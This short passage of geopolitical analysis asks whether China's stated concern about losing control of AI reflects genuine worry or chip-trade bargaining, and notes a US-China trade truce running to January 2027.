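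China has publicly expressed concern about losing control of AI since at least 2023, so this concern can't be only a tactic in the latest dispute over chips. But the United States had already begun restricting chip exports to China by then, so bargaining may have influenced even the early statements. If trade holds the dialogue together, the dialogue should weaken when trade relations do. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
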